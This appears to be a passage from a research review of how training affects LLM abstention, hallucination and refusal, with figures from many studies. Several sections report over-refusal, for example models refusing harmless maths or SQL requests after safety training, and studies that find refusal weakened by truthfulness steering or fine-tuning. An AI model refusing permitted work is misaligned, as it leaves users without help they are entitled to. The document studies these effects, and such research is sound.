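*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures and offers two explanations. The first is that the model often can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose a training set contains 100 questions about minor actresses, and the model can answer 30 of them but can't tell which 30. It is then trained to decline 70 and answer 30. The best it can do is give "I don't know" a probability of 70% on every question, as in the "blind guess" Kang and colleagues described. If it always chooses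 its most likely response, it declines all 100, including the 30 it could have answered.

Zhu and colleagues checked for such overlap by comparing the model's internal representations of the questions. For each question labelled "I don't know", they looked for the most similar question that kept its answer. Many of these pairs had nearly identical representations, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

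Their second explanation is that the labels go out of date during training. Fine-tuning can make a model better at using what it already knows, so it may become able to answer a question still labelled "I don't know". The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct only on MMLU questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Afterwards, the probability it gave the correct option had risen on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. Any rise counts, even one from 10% to 15%, so the share of these questions that the model became able to answer may be smaller.

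Their remedy, CRaFT, does a trial run of this kind before assigning labels. It labels a question "I don't know" only if the model usually gets it wrong and did not improve on it in the trial run, and it prioritizes the questions on which the model's answers are least certain.

A low score after training doesn't prove that the model declined questions it could have answered, because fine-tuning can also damage recall. The best test is to give the declined questions to the original model. *DeclineCraft* (2026) does this for questions that a model answers from a mixture of memory and retrieved documents. After fine-tuning with Trust-Align, accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller of two models and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which its original version had answered correctly. For the larger model, the original version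 had correctly answered 52.4% of 401 declined questions. *DeclineCraft* tests these models outside the setting they were trained for, so they may do better in that setting.

The proportion of unanswerable questions in training also affects recall and abstention. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a study of models that answer personal questions from several kinds of media, a model trained without unanswerable questions had 43.0% recall on answerable ones and almost never abstained correctly. When training used equal numbers of both, recall fell to 24.3% and the model correctly abstained on 63.0% of unanswerable questions. With 0.6 unanswerable questions for each answerable one, recall was almost at its level before training, and the model still abstained on a substantial share of unanswerable questions.

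### How much a wrong answer should cost

Whether a model should give up some correct answers to avoid false ones depends on how harmful the false ones are. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. The instructions state a confidence threshold *t*, and the model scores

1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer.

If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

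*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only if the model is right more than 90% of the time.

The rule can be applied to the two models from the 100-question example, where Model A gets 50 right and 50 wrong, and Model B gets 45 right, 15 wrong and declines 40:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | A model that always declines |
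|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −400 | −90 | 0 |

Plain accuracy prefers A, but B wins at any threshold above 0.125. At 0.75, B does no better than a model that never answers, and at 0.9 it does worse. (Kalai and colleagues give the cost at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

In this table, B gives the same answers at every threshold. A better model would decline more questions when its instructions set a higher threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. They argue that without a stated threshold no single model can be best for everyone, because users differ in how much a false answer harms them.

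They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

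### TruthRL's three-valued reward

A developer can also use such a rule as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai's rule at a threshold of 0.5. They trained the model with GRPO, which favours answers that score above the average.

If a model abstains once and answers wrongly once, a two-valued reward gives both responses −1, so training doesn't favour either. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so training makes it more probable. In general, an abstention scores above the average whenever more of the sampled answers are wrong than right.

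The reward therefore causes some loss of recall, even if the model's confidence estimates are perfectly accurate. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, training favours declining to answer. By declining ten such questions, the model would avoid about seven false answers but lose about three correct ones.

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the average percentages when the models had no documents to consult, with declined answers calculated as the remainder:

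| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

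On Llama, the three-valued reward reduced wrong answers by 32.6 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. On Qwen, it reduced wrong answers even more, but it also reduced correct answers by 4.1 points, nearly a fifth of the model's original total. Wei, Yang and colleagues attribute the extra abstentions to better recognition of what the model doesn't know rather than excessive caution. The Llama results fit that explanation better than the Qwen results.

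The comparison with the starting model also understates how much abstention reduces the share of correct answers. Training with the two-valued reward, which differs only in how it treats abstention, raised that share on both models. Relative to that version, abstaining lowered the share by 5.7 points on Llama and 10.0 on Qwen.

R-Tuning lost far more correct answers, even though the team labelled a question "I don't know" only if the model failed it in all 256 attempts. Some of the loss came from ordinary SFT rather than abstention. Training without any "I don't know" labels accounted for 7.3 of the 12.2 points lost on Llama, but only 1.4 of the 12.9 lost on Qwen.

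The same caution applies to the paper's most dramatic result. Before training, the Llama model solved 83.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that none of the methods trained on. After R-Tuning it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. But after ordinary SFT it solved only 16.3%, perhaps because it had learned to give short answers without working them out. The ordinary SFT model therefore got wrong most of the problems that the R-Tuning model declined. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

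Changing the reward for abstaining should move the threshold. If abstaining scores *r*, and right and wrong answers still score +1 and −1, answering pays only when *p* is greater than (1 + *r*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
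| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for every correct one lost. Then raising it to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones. This is expected, since answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right are mostly right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in other small models, which abstained more and answered fewer questions correctly as the reward rose.

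### Leaving the decision outside the model

Another option is to let the model answer every question and use a separate system to withhold the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with abstention training. The paper points out that a comparison is fair only if both systems answer the same share of questions, which it calls *coverage*. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right might look more reliable than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, but the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers.

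At a fixed coverage *c*, they split the error rate among the answers given into three parts:

error rate = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_answer − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_decline

Here *r*₀ is the error rate before any abstention. *G*_answer is the net number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_decline is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

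Suppose Model B from the 100-question example gives the same answers as Model A but withholds 40 of them. It must have withheld 35 wrong answers and five right ones. *G*_answer is 0, *G*_decline is 35 ÷ 40 = 0.875, and the error rate is 0.5/0.6 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.875 = 0.25. If B had withheld 40 answers at random, *G*_decline would be 0.5 and the error rate would still be 0.5, although B would make 20 fewer false statements. Giving fewer false answers therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to identify the questions it would get wrong.

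Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this formula to TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model had answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined incorrectly. An outside filter that resampled the original model's answers and withheld those with the most varied meanings did just as well, at 84.6%. The training mostly improved the model's answers, which accounted for TruthRL's remaining advantage and contributed an average of 5.1 points.

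This suggested a simpler method, TAPS, which trains the model only to answer correctly and then adds a filter. With a probe of the model's activations as the filter, the error rate at equal coverage was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of a third method, UCPO. The lead over TruthRL is small, and TAPS won only 17 of those 27 comparisons, but its lead over the other two methods is much clearer.

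TAPS needs a filter fitted to the trained model, because training for accuracy often weakened the model's signals of confidence. Refitting the probe after training largely solved this. Liu found a similar problem in some aligned models, which give the same answer each time they are asked a question, whether it is right or wrong.

For factual recall, the outside filter has the advantage of keeping the answers it withholds, so a developer can lower the threshold for a user who checks every answer and raise it for one who doesn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found it hard to make this kind of adjustment to a model trained to abstain. They report that TruthRL's coverage barely moved even when they retrained it with different rewards. But in the CRAG experiment above, the share of declined questions more than doubled, so the difficulty may depend on the questions or on access to documents.

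A developer can also set the filter by how many correct answers it may withhold. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for questions about images. At its two preset thresholds, the filter added correct abstentions on new images and kept every correct answer. The result covers a single task, but it shows that abstention can improve without losing correct answers.

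### Reasoning training can reduce abstention

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. This training can make a model less likely to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on questions with no answer. All four declined less often afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The models already declined rarely before training, on average no more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions.

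To restore abstention, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by deleting a necessary fact, for instance, or making a condition vague. The model earned 1 point for solving a solvable problem or for answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else. The table shows percentages after ordinary training and after training with the altered problems:

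| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems: declined | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 |
| Unanswerable factual questions: declined | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K): correct | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 |
| Harder problems (MATH-500): correct | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 43 → 40 |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023): correct | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 |

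The fourth model, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, barely changed on the word problems with a 10% share and needed a share of about 30% before it learned to decline.

The reward partly explains why models lose correct answers on solvable problems. Suppose a share *q* of the training problems is unsolvable and the model can't tell which ones. Declining then earns an average reward of *q*, and answering earns (1 − *q*) × *p*, where *p* is the chance of solving a solvable problem. With *q* at 10%, the model does better to decline whenever *p* is below 11%. With *q* at 30%, the cut-off is 43%, and with *q* at 50% the model never gains by answering. Real models can partly tell the two kinds of problem apart, so the effect is milder, but when the unsolvable share was raised to 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy still fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

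Some of the altered problems were also solvable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged about 87% of them successful, so the training data probably included problems that the model could have solved but earned a point for declining.

Shi and colleagues take the improvement on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, which goes beyond the evidence. The factual test consists of questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model could decline 99% of them because it had learned to decline unusual questions, or factual questions in general. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so it did not measure how many facts the models stopped stating.

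The models may also depend on being told they can abstain. Shi and colleagues ended every question with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained with such an instruction in half its prompts never abstained when the test prompts omitted it.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning training on a much wider range of questions. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some of these questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary details or ask about events after the model's training. Abstention included expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or pointing out the problem, as well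 as saying "I don't know". A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects they had trained on. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy but did not help it abstain, and on one dataset made it abstain less.

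In AbstentionBench, reasoning models' chains of thought often contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. This would explain why a prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models in AbstentionBench, without causing many more needless abstentions.

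Unlike most studies of abstention, the study also compares a base model with its aligned versions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and the Tulu 3 model built from it after each stage of training. SFT and DPO generally improved both abstention and accuracy on answerable questions, but the model abstained much less on questions with missing details after SFT. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced abstention.

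The early stages of ordinary alignment made this model more accurate and more likely to abstain. Part of the accuracy gain may come from better instruction following, since a base model can have learned an answer and still fail to give it in a form the judge accepts. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer training methods may handle uncertainty differently.

An outsider can't learn the same thing from a finished commercial model's scores unless the company also publishes the base model's results on the same questions. OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, but it covered calibration on multiple-choice questions, not how many facts the model could recall.

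## Does greater truthfulness weaken the refusal of harmful requests?

Greater truthfulness can weaken the refusal of harmful requests, but there is little evidence of a general conflict. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, raised a small Llama model's score on TruthfulQA and found that the model also answered more harmful requests. Safety fell only slightly with small gains in truthfulness but a great deal with large ones. A broader study of other models found that reducing hallucination usually had few side effects. Conversely, safety training can teach a model to withhold information that is true and harmless.

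### Steering a model towards truthful answers

Mahmoud and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They first applied two published methods that change a model's activations during generation without changing its weights. Inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens *attention heads* associated with truthful answers. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another.) TruthX shifts the activations in a direction that a separate network has learnt to associate with truth. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score. On StrongREJECT and on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, they also raised its *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that draw an answer a safety classifier judges unsafe.

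The team then steered the model with adjustable strength. They found a direction in the activations that made false answers more likely, and pushed the model the opposite way. A more negative number means a stronger push away from false answers:

| Steering strength | TruthfulQA score | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
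| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strength −2, the TruthfulQA score is 1.2 points higher than without steering, and compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests is 1.4 points higher. The gain in truthfulness could easily be chance, because even if the test had used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the choice of questions would typically move a score near 15% by more than a point. Gentle steering did little damage to safety, but it may not have made the model more truthful.

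The clear gains in truthfulness came with large losses in safety. Going from −2 to −3 raised TruthfulQA by 4.6 points and harmful compliance on AdvBench by 25.7 points. Going from −3 to −4 raised TruthfulQA by only 2.8 points and harmful compliance by another 40.8.

The rise is too abrupt to look like a steady trade-off between safety and truthfulness. Strong steering may damage the model more generally, and refusal may be just one of the behaviours affected. Some of the published sample answers open with broken phrases such as "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy". But general damage can't be the whole explanation, because it shouldn't make the model better at TruthfulQA. Separating the two effects would require testing the steered model on unrelated tasks and comparing it with one steered equally strongly in a random direction. Mahmoud and colleagues report neither test for this experiment.

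Steering may also have made the model more willing to answer any request directly. That would increase compliance with harmful requests, and it could also raise the TruthfulQA score if definite answers are scored more favourably. The table evidently uses a different measure from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, on which the same unsteered model scores 34.8%.

The team also applied ITI to three Llama 2 chat models. Harmful compliance on AdvBench was 26.0% for the 7B model, 8.9% for the 13B model and 20.6% for the 70B model. They describe this as the same trend at a larger scale, but they give no scores for these models without ITI, so we can't tell how much of the compliance ITI caused.

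### Attention heads that affect both behaviours

To explain the result, the researchers estimated how much each attention head contributes to false answers and to refusals, and found that some heads contribute to both. On their account, steering towards truth weakens the heads that promote false answers, and the model refuses less because some of those heads also support refusal. Interfering with the shared heads in the original model also made it comply with harmful requests more often, which confirms that these heads matter for refusal.

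This explanation is plausible, but the overlap needs to be measured better. Mahmoud and colleagues call it "notable" without giving its size. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so if 100 of them affected false answers and 100 affected refusals, about ten would appear on both lists by chance. The researchers also looked for refusal heads using 157 harmful requests that the steered model had already answered, so they were more likely to find heads that steering affects.

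The paper's abstract goes further and concludes that the overlap leads alignment methods to suppress factual knowledge. The steering experiments show that pushing a model towards truth can weaken refusal, but they don't test the abstract's conclusion. They don't show that stronger refusal makes a model less accurate, and they don't compare the results with the pretrained model.

It is also unclear what steering changes when a model handles a harmful request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. A steered model might therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

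### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a remedy. Protecting whole attention heads would also block useful learning, because one head can serve several purposes. The team instead uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Only about 80 features are active at a time here, so each tends to have a more specific role than a whole head.

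The team identified features linked to refusal from about 200 harmful requests the model had refused, and features linked to false answers from 500 commonsense questions paired with wrong answers. They then discarded any feature that appeared in both groups. The remaining refusal features define a set of directions, and the method removes the part of each update that lies along them. This is the same kind of projection as in OGPSA, but it protects refusals instead of general abilities.

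The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions and tested it on seven sets of commonsense and language tasks. MC1, in the last column, is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the true option a higher probability than any false one. The task averages below are recalculated from the seven published scores:

| Training | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Average on seven tasks | TruthfulQA MC1 |
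|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.77% | 0.32% | 67.2% | 34.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.23% | 9.90% | 68.7% | 34.6% |
| LoRA | 2.88% | 0.96% | 76.4% | 33.2% |
| LoRA with refusal features protected | 0.58% | 0.00% | 75.1% | 36.5% |

The paper claims that its method improves task performance by about 19 points over plain fine-tuning. This figure uses a printed average of 56.15% for plain fine-tuning, but the seven scores in that row average 68.7%, so the real gain is about 6 points. LoRA accounts for all of that gain, since ordinary LoRA without any protection scored 1.3 points higher than the protected version.

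LoRA is also the fairer baseline for safety. The percentages are consistent with a set of 520 AdvBench requests, which would mean 48 unsafe answers after plain fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA and three with the refusal features protected. Protecting those features reduced unsafe answers compared with LoRA, but by less than it did compared with plain fine-tuning.

The gain on TruthfulQA is only 1.7 points, or about 14 questions, which could be due to chance. It also came from training on commonsense questions. The team didn't combine the protection with ITI, TruthX or their own steering, so nobody knows whether the protection would allow the larger gains in truthfulness without the loss of safety.

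Plain fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench twelvefold while the TruthfulQA score fell slightly. This is evidence against the idea that refusals weaken because a model becomes more truthful.

There is good evidence, though, that the method protects refusals. When the researchers protected randomly chosen features instead, AdvBench compliance was 3.08%, about the same as with ordinary LoRA. In a harder test, 10% of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. AdvBench compliance was then 86% after plain fine-tuning, 55% after LoRA, 40% with random features protected and 4% with the refusal features protected.

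Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals needed much less protection. Plain fine-tuning on the harmless data left its compliance on AdvBench at 0.19%, although its compliance on StrongREJECT rose from 1.28% to 3.51%. Plain fine-tuning therefore weakens refusals more in some models than in others.

### Do other models show the same conflict?

Results from one small model and one test can't establish a general conflict between truthfulness and refusal. TruthfulQA is a weak test of recall, and all the steering results from Mahmoud's team come from Llama models.

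The closest thing to a replication is *SteeringSafety*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025). They tried five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured the effects on 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination and other behaviours. They steered separately against two kinds of hallucination: mishandling a supplied text, for instance by contradicting it, and giving unsupported answers to questions drawn from Wikipedia. The second is closer to a test of recall.

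They report that successful reductions in hallucination generally had minimal side effects. In one setting, however, steering Llama 3.1 8B to handle supplied text better made it less reliable at refusing harmful requests, which resembles Mahmoud's result. It also became more biased and did worse on moral judgements. Llama 3.1 8B is a close relative of the model Mahmoud's team used.

The generally mild side effects are only limited reassurance, because the steering often did little to improve truthfulness. None of the methods improved Gemma's or Qwen's accuracy much on the Wikipedia questions, and an intervention that barely improves truthfulness can't show whether greater truthfulness makes a model less safe. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, two methods improved accuracy on those questions by roughly 50% over the starting level. Siu and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens, so they could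 have missed harmful content that would appear only in longer replies.

Their results support the suspicion that strong steering causes general damage. By default, they rejected any steering that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much (an average KL divergence above 0.1). Without this limit, steering against hallucination became more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them. The partly unsafe Llama model came from this more selective setting.

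They suggest this may happen because a model stores many features in a limited number of dimensions, so changing one also changes others. They present this as a hypothesis that their data can't establish. Mahmoud's account of shared attention heads is a more specific version of the same idea and deserves similar caution.

### Harmless information that safety training withholds

Safety training can also reduce the number of true statements a user receives, even if the model has retained the facts. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate this with a question about race and crime that contains a slur. The aligned model refuses to answer, while a second answer, which the paper presents as truthful, lists six crime rates and credits them to the FBI. But all six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model almost certainly made them up. The extra answers from a model that refuses less can therefore still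 be false.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines why models refuse harmless requests. Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also includes ordinary phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Training can link these harmless cues, which the paper calls *refusal triggers*, to refusal as well.

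To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only their harmless parts. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behavior had already been removed. The model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before this training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 96.4% of looser versions that shared less of the original wording and content.

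Developers usually try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. When general instructions of this kind carried 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71.4% of the rewritten requests and 45.4% of the looser versions. Xue and colleagues argue that general instructions don't resemble the triggers closely enough. They instead used the rewritten requests themselves, paired with helpful answers:

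| Test | Before safety training | Refusals and about 22,000 general examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation (Koala): refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K): refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database code (SQL-1K): refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-sounding (OR-Bench): refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful (Sorry-Bench): answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
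| Harmful (HEx-PHI): answered | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but also led to a few more answers to harmful requests. According to the text, refusals fell below their starting level, but in the table they remained above it on all these tests. Refusing 59% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests would still frustrate many users.

The refusals of school mathematics problems show that refusal training can spread to harmless questions. A similar effect could explain part of the SimpleQA loss that Sun and colleagues measured, since their safety examples all ended in refusals. This spread isn't inevitable, however. When Xue's team used reinforcement learning with the same general examples, the model refused none of the mathematics problems, although it refused 98.5% of the suspicious-sounding requests.

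These tests detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They don't check whether the answers that replace the refusals are correct, so fewer refusals alone don't prove that the model states more facts.

Comparing finished models gives a more hopeful picture. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, the results for four of the models were:

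| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen refused fewer harmless requests than Llama and also answered fewer harmful ones, so Llama's extra refusals weren't necessary for its level of safety. Airavata refused many harmless requests and still answered many harmful ones. Each model could still have its own trade-off between the two measures, which differences in data and training methods could hide when we compare models from different companies. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't mean that a developer can adjust one measure without affecting the other. The harmful compliance rates also depend on the judge, since the study's two judging models disagreed substantially about which answers were unsafe.

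### Giving the safe part of an answer

A developer can also reduce over-refusal by allowing partial answers. Older safety training often teaches the model either to comply or to refuse, and the model's choice depends heavily on how the user phrases the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for setting off fireworks remotely when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

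OpenAI's alternative, *safe completion*, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related request earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer is very helpful (1.0) but clearly unsafe (0). It earns nothing. A bare refusal that is safe (1.0) but barely helpful (0.1) earns 0.1, and a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details (1.0 for safety, 0.6 for helpfulness) earns 0.6. Training therefore favours giving the permitted part of an answer, or a useful alternative if no part of it is safe.

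The team trained two matched models, one with refusals and the other with safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a model rate the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and about as safe as the other model on the rest. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

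On the rating scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with only general safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point without giving any of the requested information. The large gain on malicious requests therefore doesn't mean that the model revealed more facts. The small gain on harmless requests is more relevant to over-refusal.

Human reviewers also preferred the new method. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's.

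OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5, released in 2025. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training method.

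Later work keeps refusals but makes them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adjusts a model's activations so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on a refusal statement, on the reasons for refusing, and on both.

Yuan and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness but not factual accuracy. A partial answer may give the user true information or a falsehood where a refusal would have given neither. Their helpfulness score could reward either, because the grader rates how well an answer serves the user's goal and doesn't check its claims against a source.
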